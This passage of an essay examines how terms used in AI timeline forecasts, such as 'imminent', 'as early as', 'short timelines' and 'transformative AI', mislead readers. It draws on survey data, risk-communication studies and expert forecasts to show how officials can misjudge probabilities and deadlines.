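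One possible remedy is to state a nearer window alongside the main one. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, found that this reduced the lean when the forecast ran from 24 hours to a week, but did not remove it when the forecast ran from a week to a year. That is discouraging for AI forecasts, which cover decades. Some agencies state several windows anyway, which at least spares readers from guessing how the risk is spread. The US Geological Survey, for example, says its aftershock forecasts cover a day, a week, a month and a year.

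People also struggle to compare probabilities that cover different time windows. When Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked participants whether to evacuate a hypothetical town, more of them chose to evacuate in the less likely of two scenarios, because many misunderstood how the probability related to the time window. An AI forecast could easily cause the same confusion. At a steady rate, "40% within ten years" amounts to about 5% a year, which is a lower annual risk than "10% within one year", even though it sounds worse. Forecasters make such errors too. Sparks and two colleagues surveyed 70 scientists at volcano observatories about eruption likelihoods, and 71% gave answers that were inconsistent in some way when the phrasing of the question changed.

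### "Imminent"

"Imminent" means that something is close and implies that it is time to act. In law, whether an attack is imminent can determine whether a government may use force. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later argued that such an attack could be justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His formula doesn't include the word "imminent", but lawyers still cite the Caroline test as the classic standard for an imminent attack. Few AI forecasts would come close to meeting it, because a government with a year's warning has time to deliberate.

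A US Justice Department white paper from November 2011 used "imminent" in a much looser sense. It concerned the killing abroad of an American citizen who was a senior leader of al-Qaeda. The department's lawyers argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence that a specific attack would take place in the immediate future. They reasoned that such leaders were always planning attacks and that the government might get few opportunities to stop them. Under this argument, the opportunity to act had to be close to ending, but the attack itself needed no date. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that this deprived the word of its ordinary meaning.

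In the United States, "imminent threat" is a category of emergency alert sent to mobile phones. To qualify, a threat must be severe or extreme, require action immediately or within the hour, and be either already observed or more likely than not. Christiano's 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year would meet the severity requirement but not those for urgency and likelihood. Official categories can also mislead. Papale argues in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* that the levels volcanologists use to warn of eruptions imply an ability to predict that their knowledge of the volcano does not support.

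People writing about AI have used "imminent" for much longer periods.

| Where the word appears | What counts as imminent |
|---|---|
| Met Office gale warnings | Within six hours |
| US mobile phone alerts | Action needed now or within the hour |
| Caroline test | No time to deliberate |
| 2011 white paper | Few chances left to act; no date needed |
| AI commentary | Anything from next year to "decades or years" |

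Writers use "imminent" for different lengths of time. At the short end, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) refers to "imminent super-intelligence" when discussing forecasts that next year AI will be able to do tasks that take people years. The summary of *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) dismisses claims of an "imminent AGI apocalypse", though the warnings the paper describes are about the end of this decade. A news story from January 2026, *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentions predictions that AGI would arrive "within decades or years" and then immediately discusses doubts about its "imminence".

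Naam and Hattiangadi's group both use "imminent" to describe forecasts they are criticising. The word makes a forecast easier to dismiss, because a prediction that something is imminent looks like a false alarm if it hasn't happened within a few months. That delay wouldn't refute a forecast of a 40% chance by the end of 2029.

A distant AI danger could be imminent in a sense close to the white paper's. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be counting down to when they talk about timelines, including a particular capability, a visible AI takeover, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If that point were one year away and the takeover ten, an official would have one year to act. But a forecaster who means this has to explain why the opportunity to act will close then. Otherwise any danger, however remote,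 could be called imminent.

### "As early as" and a November headline

"As early as 2027" gives the early end of a forecast, but not the probability of an arrival that early or where the remaining probability lies. There is also no convention for how probable an arrival that early has to be. "As early as January 2027" would have accurately described Brendan Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder, but it would have left out the 23 years between his 10% and 90% dates.

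Readers may not realise that a date introduced by "as early as" is an extreme. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that speakers tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, while listeners take it to mean that the outcome is fairly probable. If "as early as" works the same way, readers will mistake the earliest date in a range for a best guess.

On 19 November 2026 the trade publication Defense One ran Croxton's (2026) article *'I was seriously wrong'*, whose headline continued, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology for US government readers, reprinted it under the same headline. "May" indicates the probability no better than "could" did in the International Business Times headline, and "as soon as" gives only the earliest possible date.

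Several people had given much more exact forecasts in the nine days before it appeared.

| Forecast | Event | Window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | About 1 in 3 |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | AI that can fully automate AI research | In 2027 | Under 50%, "but not so far under" |

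For Lifland and colleagues, 2027 was close to the middle of the forecast. A defence official who took "as soon as next year" to mean a small chance would have badly underestimated the probability they gave that date. The headline was also too short to include conditions. Christiano's figure assumed that nobody slowed development, and Mowshowitz noted that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments did.

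Three days later, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) dropped the same forecast's uncertainty in the opposite direction. It reported the 35–65% range correctly, but then summarised it as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." At the bottom of that range, the odds are nearly two to one against. Tadepalli's objection did not depend on the summary. He argued that METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic bears on the automation of AI research, but leaves open whether automated research would then lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything else. But a reader who remembered only the summary would count the forecast as wrong if 2027 passed without superintelligence, even though the forecast put the chance of that at 35% or more.

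A headline can include a number without getting longer. "Expert sees one-in-three chance of superintelligent AI by November 2027" would have conveyed Christiano's estimate in ten words, one fewer than Defense One used after the opening quotation. It omits his condition, "without a slowdown", which would add three words. Naming the year also prevents later misreading. "Next year" meant 2027 when the article appeared, but an official who finds the headline in a search in January will read it as 2028.

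The earliest plausible date is useful for some decisions. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and an official can apply that test knowing only the earliest date. But he thinks a plan is also bad if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. The official needs the rest of the forecast to apply that second test.

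### "Near-term" and "long-term"

AI policy documents often sort problems into "near-term" and "long-term". Some fields define these labels as specific time windows. The latest full assessment by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defined the near term as 2021–2040 and the long term as 2081–2100. A climate official who moved to AI policy might therefore call an event expected in 2035 "near-term", while most people working on AI in 2020 would have called it "long-term".

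In AI policy, "near-term" and "long-term" have usually meant more than dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that researchers were using the labels inconsistently and conflating four distinctions: whether a problem comes from today's systems or much more capable ones, whether its effects are immediate or far off, whether it is well understood or speculative, and whether its harms are ordinary or extreme. The shorthand caught on because these distinctions often, though not always, coincide.

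*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises a paper that defines near-term issues as those that are fairly well understood, have concrete examples and relate to recent progress in machine learning. Long-term issues include those that might arise far in the future from much more advanced AI, as well as long-term impacts on areas such as race relations and international security. A biased hiring system already in use could therefore belong to both groups, because the technology is current and the damage to race relations could last for generations.

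An AI takeover would come from more advanced systems than today's, it would be extreme, and experts disagree sharply about whether it will happen. By those tests it is a long-term issue, but in November 2026 Christiano put the chance of it happening within a year at about 10%. A ministry that had given "long-term AI risks" to a unit reporting in 2035 would have classified the problem by its subject, then scheduled the work as if "long-term" meant the risk was far off.

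Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to describe their work on each of the four dimensions, which would have kept the subject of the work separate from its timing. An article from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, instead proposes studying the period between the two, by asking what current research trends could lead to in five to fifteen years. The article argues that this is close enough for current evidence to be a guide and far enough away that the effects are not yet entrenched. The proposal usefully gives numbers, but it also depends on a timeline, because anyone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' forecast would expect AI to be able to do all white-collar work in less than five years.

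## "Short" and "long" timelines

AI researchers say that someone who expects advanced AI early "has short timelines" and that someone who expects it late "has long timelines". Like "tall", both words depend on a comparison, in this case with what other AI researchers currently expect. An official who doesn't follow the field won't know what those expectations are, and they have changed so much that a 15-year forecast counted as short in 2016 and as long in 2025.

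### A forecast or a deadline

In most offices a timeline is a schedule, and a short one means the work is due soon. An official who hears that Anthropic's staff "have short timelines" could reasonably conclude that the company has set an early launch date. The mistake matters because whoever sets a schedule can extend it, and large projects usually run late. The official might ask the company to delay, or assume the work will take a few years longer. Neither response suits a forecast, which should already allow for delays.

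The verbs "shorten" and "lengthen" cause similar confusion. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes "shortening my timelines again", by which he means that he has changed his mind about when AI will transform the world. When Mowshowitz writes that timelines will become longer if companies or governments limit the pace of development, he means that the AI itself will arrive later. So a witness who tells a committee that "we need to lengthen timelines" is probably asking for a slowdown, but a listener could take it as a criticism of somebody's forecast.

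Neither Wark's survey nor the New Zealand experiments included the phrase "short timelines". The idea that people read it as a deadline is an inference from ordinary English, and officials who deal with AI every week may rarely read it that way. An adviser can check by asking the official which year the phrase brings to mind.

### How 15 years went from short to long

In 2016 it was bold to claim that AI had even a 10% chance of transforming the world within 20 years. Karnofsky (2016) made that claim in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which was planning to make AI risk a priority. He put the probability at 10% or more. He was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident only that it would support 1%.

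Karnofsky cited a survey in which leading researchers, on average, gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2034. He thought the survey supported his view but gave it little weight because he believed many respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers. Open Philanthropy called its own view of the odds "very contentious" in a separate note on what it meant by "transformative AI".

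Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, quotes him in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) as a prominent example of very short timelines.

In her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner used Karnofsky's post to show how much timelines had shortened. She noted that Karnofsky had needed 8,500 words to justify odds of one in ten by 2036. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence it would arrive in, say, the next 30 years.

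Each label implied a policy position. The short-timelines camp wanted to start work immediately on safety research, international agreement and security at AI companies, because these preparations could take decades. The long-timelines camp wanted to ignore advanced AI and deal with the harms of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. Toner considered this disagreement perfectly sensible.

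By 2025 many people in the long camp expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is what the short camp used to say. Ord's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. But preparing had not become any quicker, so if it takes decades, a 20-year forecast was as good a reason to start in 2025 as in 2016. An official who learned in 2016 that "long timelines" meant there was nothing to prepare for would draw the wrong conclusion from the same words in 2025.

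| Period | "Short" | "Long" |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | Perhaps within 10 or 20 years | Not within 30 years, if ever |
| 2025 | Within about five years | 10 to 20 years |
| November 2026 | Months, or a median in early 2028 | No agreed number of years |

The 2026 figures come from people reacting to METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Häggström wrote that enormous changes "may well happen within months rather than years". *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) called timelines to superintelligence "very short now, perhaps with a median in early 2028".

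This comparison also applies only among people who work on AI. One reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had become short only in the tech circles she knew. The reader reported that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered, "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought AI researchers might equally be underestimating physics. Those physicists would have called Erdil's 2045 a short timeline.

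### Short for one event and long for another

The same person can also have a short timeline for one event and a long timeline for another. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) notes that even people who are fairly sceptical of AI catastrophe now expect AGI in ten years, or five, or think it has already arrived. She suspects that many of them remain calm because they have very short timelines to AGI but very long timelines to AI changing the physical world.

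Cotra suggests a question that would reveal this disagreement. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, robots, spacecraft and other hardware. How many years of progress at the old human pace would those fields make in each calendar year? Someone who answers "two" and someone who answers "fifty" both have short timelines to the AI, but an industry minister would need very different plans depending on which was right.

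In November 2026, Tadepalli used "long timelines" for a similar view. He wrote that people with long timelines usually expect outside obstacles, such as the need to collect data in other fields, to slow the step from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at everything. Such a person could agree with Lifland and colleagues that automated AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 and still "have long timelines". If an aide told an official only that this person has long timelines, the official would not learn about the 2027 forecast.

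### "Long" compared with what governments do

Officials can better judge whether a timeline is short or long by comparing it with the dates they already work to than with the opinions of AI researchers. For example, the forecaster mentioned earlier has a median of October 2032 for AI that can do all remote work, which would count as "medium" in METR's research note.

| What the official is planning | When it ends | Chance that the AI arrives first |
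|---|---|---|
| The next term of the House of Representatives | January 2029 | 18% |
| The next presidential term | January 2033 | 51% |
| The EU's next seven-year budget | End of 2034 | 61% |
| A nuclear reactor, started in January 2027, that takes ten years | End of 2036 | 67% |
| A treaty, started in January 2027, that takes 21 years | End of 2047 | 82% |

A member of the House who cares only about the next two years could fairly call this forecast long, but an EU official drafting the budget could not, because the AI will probably arrive before the budget period ends.

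Some reactors and treaties take a decade or more. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years from the first concrete in 2013 to commercial operation in 2023. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took 21 years from the opening of negotiations in 1973 to its entry into force. Governments can move faster. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years from the first American draft to its entry into force. On this forecast, a treaty started in January 2027 and completed just as quickly would still have a 46% chance of coming too late.

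### Ord's case for "broad timelines"

Ord thinks most people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, spreading their probability over a wide range of dates. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, since that would mean thinking it very unlikely that some of their equals see things more clearly. He also points out that most forecasters already have wide ranges. In Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Even Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short camp, had one that ran from 2027 to after 2050.

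Ord's own median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gave much the same figures in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin. They recorded it in July, four months before METR's estimate, so his figures don't take that estimate into account.

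Ord's forecast is wide enough to support the usual claims of both camps. People worried about AI often say that the world could be transformed in just a few years, and Ord gives that a 10% chance of happening within three. More cautious people tend to say that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few, which is also true on his forecast. Ord thinks much of the apparent disagreement arises because the worried camp talks about the early dates, since those would matter most, while the cautious camp talks about the more probable ones.

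Some of the disagreement is real, though. In the forecast that Ord quotes, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Ord's interval implies about 10% by then for his own, slightly different milestone. Both forecasts are broad, but an official deciding whether to prepare before 2029 would want to know which is closer to the truth. "Broad" therefore shares some of the weakness of "short" and "long", because it describes the shape of a forecast without giving the numbers.

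Ord told Wiblin that the best short summary of when AI will come is "We don't know". He saw that a minister might misuse this by treating the experts' uncertainty as permission to assume the most convenient date. He compared the situation to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, because a year is too short to build defences against lava. It should also start building the defences in case it has ten years.

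"We don't know" also fits too many forecasts. Someone who gave advanced AI a 1% chance by 2050 could say it as honestly as Ord. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Broad Timelines* asked how to explain this to ordinary people, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" that it will happen before 2030, and think it will "probably happen before 2040". The dates make this more informative, but "can't rule out" is as vague as "could". Most of Wark's readers would take "probably" to mean about 75%, while Ord's own forecast gives only a little over 50% by 2040.

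### "Timelines are long, so action can wait"

This argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI will not arrive for many years.
2. Governments can finish preparing in less time than that.
3. They will be able to tell when they need to start.
4. Starting now would cost more than waiting.

People usually state only the first and support it with a late median, which doesn't rule out an early arrival. Ord's median was twelve years away when he published it, but he still gave a 20% chance of arrival within five years. He compares officials who ignore such odds to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

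Whether governments could finish in time depends on what they are preparing. If "long" means more than 30 years, as it once did, they have time for almost anything, including a treaty as complex as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. If it means 12 years, they have time to set up a regulator but perhaps not to negotiate a difficult treaty and bring it into force.

The hope of knowing when to start has the least support. Over one five-year period, according to Forethought, the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. A government that planned to start 20 years before AGI would have had 30 years to spare at the beginning of that period and been 15 years late by the end. Most of the forecasters Todd scored made the same kind of error. Ord doubts the uncertainty will clear up until the events are already happening, when governments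 will have only hurried and blunt responses left.

Waiting to act is sometimes reasonable. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the party in power may all be different. A detailed rule written around the training methods of 2026 could be useless by then, and officials would write a better one later. But training inspectors and securing AI companies against theft would help whenever the AI arrived.

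Karnofsky quotes a well-known version of the argument from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng said the problem was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. His argument depends mostly on the lack of productive work to do, which would make waiting reasonable even if the danger were close. Distance alone is a weaker excuse once useful work is possible.

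### "Timelines are short, so only emergency measures matter"

The opposite argument is that the AI will arrive early and anything finished after that is worthless, so all effort should go into measures that take effect within months. This follows only if those measures also have a real chance of working and neglecting slower work would do little harm if the AI arrives later than expected.

Jurkovic comes close to this argument, though he addresses people who already work on AI safety, not governments. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to make its AI safe during an explosion in AI progress, only a sharp slowdown or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. He advises people without technical skills to press the AI companies to slow down voluntarily, or to lobby California for a law or executive order. He recommends lobbying Congress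 or the Trump administration only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. For technical staff, he favours work that would make a pause possible, such as measuring AI progress, but he also wants some people to keep working on superintelligence safety in case superintelligence comes soon.

"Only" would be too strong even on his own median. If there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by early 2028, there is a 50% chance that a project finishing then will be in time. Such a project is worth choosing over a quick one if it would achieve more than twice as much. Ord makes the same calculation for a book that needs five years to have an effect. On his forecast, it has a 1-in-5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. Building an institution or negotiating a treaty might achieve ten times as much as anything a government could do by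 next summer, in which case it could still be the better choice after a large discount for lateness.

Acting as though an early date were certain causes other problems if the date is wrong. Ord worries that campaigners will compromise their principles to please whoever holds power today, and that the public will stop listening to them after a few uneventful years. He was speaking about specialists, but a minister who cancelled every slow project in 2026 would be in a similar position in 2032 if the early date had proved wrong.

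Early dates may nevertheless deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave AI research a 25% chance of full automation within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, yet argued that most people should concentrate on the early cases. The commenter reasoned that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that measures are easier to design for a world that still resembles today's. The commenter also thought that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that work aimed at it would usually still be useful if the AI came late, which is less true of the reverse.

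If, for such reasons, each hour of work does three times as much good when the AI comes early, then a 25% chance of early arrival deserves as much effort as a 75% chance of late arrival (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). The factor of three is invented, and the commenter conceded that some kinds of work might do more good if the AI comes late. But anyone who wants to ignore an early date has to argue both that it is unlikely and that the factor is small.

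Ord accepts most of this. He told Wiblin that work aimed at early dates has special advantages, and that governments give "substantially too little attention" to the possibility that AGI could come very soon. He thinks some of his own colleagues have bet too heavily on early dates, so he disagrees with the commenter mainly about how AI safety specialists should divide their time. Judging by their writing, both would advise a government that has made no plans for AI before 2029 to make some.

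### Whether the length should matter at all

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks timelines should influence strategy much less than they do. In her view, the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, and people should now be working on solutions. She wants an indefinite pause on the most advanced AI, which she says would be the right policy under a wide range of timelines. If every new forecast changes someone's plan, she argues, the plan was probably fragile. She has watched people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse.

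Calling a danger "too close" is a judgement about timelines. An indefinite pause would delay new medicines and economic growth, and a government would find those delays much harder to justify if the danger were fifty years off. Forecasts also matter for persuading people who don't yet think the danger is close, including many in government, if Ord is right.

Elmore's argument is stronger for small changes in a forecast. A government that has decided the danger is close enough to justify a pause has no reason to change its mind when the median forecast moves from 2029 to 2027. The same change could matter a great deal to an official choosing between a two-year programme and a four-year one. Before asking for another forecast, that official could check whether a median five years earlier or later would alter the decision. If it wouldn't, the official doesn't need to settle whether timelines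 are short or long.

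## "AGI", "transformative AI" and "superintelligence": words for the event

Most AI timelines predict when AGI, transformative AI or superintelligence will arrive, and many speakers use these terms interchangeably. AGI and superintelligence describe what an AI system can do, while transformative AI, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* page explains, describes AI's effects on the world. These events could happen years apart. AI might be able to do most jobs long before employers let it do them, and a system with a few extraordinary abilities could change the world while still failing at things a child can do.

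### What AI can do: AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. AI that was smarter than people but had no body couldn't do the work of nurses, cooks or electricians, and whether the jobs it could do add up to "most" economically valuable work depends on how one counts.

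In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both versions. She points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the AI. She also asks which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, and what the AI would have to be smarter at.

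*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this ambiguity by testing AI much as a psychologist tests a person. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The test covers ten abilities, taken from the theory behind most major intelligence tests and worth 10 points each. Only a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

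Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also concede that other weightings would be reasonable, and that 100% means mastering every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with people altogether. It argues that human thinking isn't general in any meaningful way, and that how quickly a system adapts to new tasks would be a clearer measure.

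The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human mental performance in "virtually all domains of interest". AGI could match people and still fall far short of that. But Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the two ideas have started to merge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, while others mean a conscious machine. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. An official who hears "AGI by 2028" should find out whether the speaker means something like a capable graduate or something far beyond any human.

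### What AI does to the world: transformative AI

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a term that didn't require human-like abilities. AI that was very good at designing experiments but poor at most other things would qualify if it sped up science enough.

Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

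- It can do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky's jobs test is also about ability, and is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Under it, transformative AI could arrive before the economy had changed much, whereas his shorter definition requires the upheaval to happen. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, required AI to transform society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. AI that could do the work but hadn't yet replaced anyone would meet Karnofsky's jobs test but not the survey's definition.

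Other researchers use "transformative AI" for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels, all of which require AI with the potential to cause change that nobody could practically reverse.

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One part of society, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
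| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | Radical shifts in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row. One forecaster could therefore give transformative AI a 90% chance by 2035 and another could give it 30% without disagreeing, if the first meant something like electricity and the second meant something like the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI could be narrowly transformative without any further technical advance if governments used it more widely for surveillance.

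In everyday speech "transformative" is weaker still. An official might use it for broadband or electric cars, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2018 White House statement that AI "is quickly transforming American life and American business". An official used to this sense could take "transformative AI is likely by 2035" to mean modest improvements, such as shorter queues at the tax office.

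Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it. It suspected this was partly because of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show what it meant, the organisation charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Few listeners will look up the chart, so a forecaster speaking to officials would do better to describe the effect, such as a world economy that doubles every two years instead of every two decades or so.

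### How the wording of the event moves the date

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Random subsets of them received different versions of some questions, so that differences in the answers would reflect the questions and not the people.

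One version, answered by 1,714 people, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, answered by 774, asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. AI Impacts had asked the same two questions in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers took part in 2016.

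| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the researchers gave a much later date for occupations. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have imagined more physical work or, despite the instructions, answered about when employers would adopt the machines. Also, only the question about tasks included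 an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing one noun, but it does show how misleading a headline could be. One adviser could truthfully tell a minister that AI researchers give machines an even chance of outdoing people at everything by 2047, within the career of someone starting work today. Another adviser, using the same survey, could say that researchers don't expect full automation to become possible until 2116.

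The form of the question affected the answers even when the event was the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the people who supplied years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had no way to tell which form was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which is how they arrived at 2047.

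These results are three years old, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still warns that different framings produce substantially different results. Comparing separate surveys is less informative because the respondents differ as well as the wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, a lower bar than "every task". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming this happens this century. The question leaves out plumbing and surgery, which should make the date earlier than 2047. But it also sets a higher standard than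 the average worker, and a different panel answered it, so nobody can say how much of the three-year difference comes from the wording.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might eventually see the release as the arrival of AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* noted that the company made no official claim to have reached AGI.

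Brockman's other remarks were vaguer. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A listener learns from this where Brockman expects people to draw the line, but not what Astra can do.

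Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was more definite, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" in a post that Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) prints in full. The post opened with the number of Nvidia processors that had trained Astra and ended with the number coming next. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

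The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, responded four days after Huang's post with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The response notes that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It therefore compares Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to ten varied tasks chosen by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

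Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities on the list. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. That month OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of that kind. But a stronger internal model found the solution, and Astra formalised and verified it.

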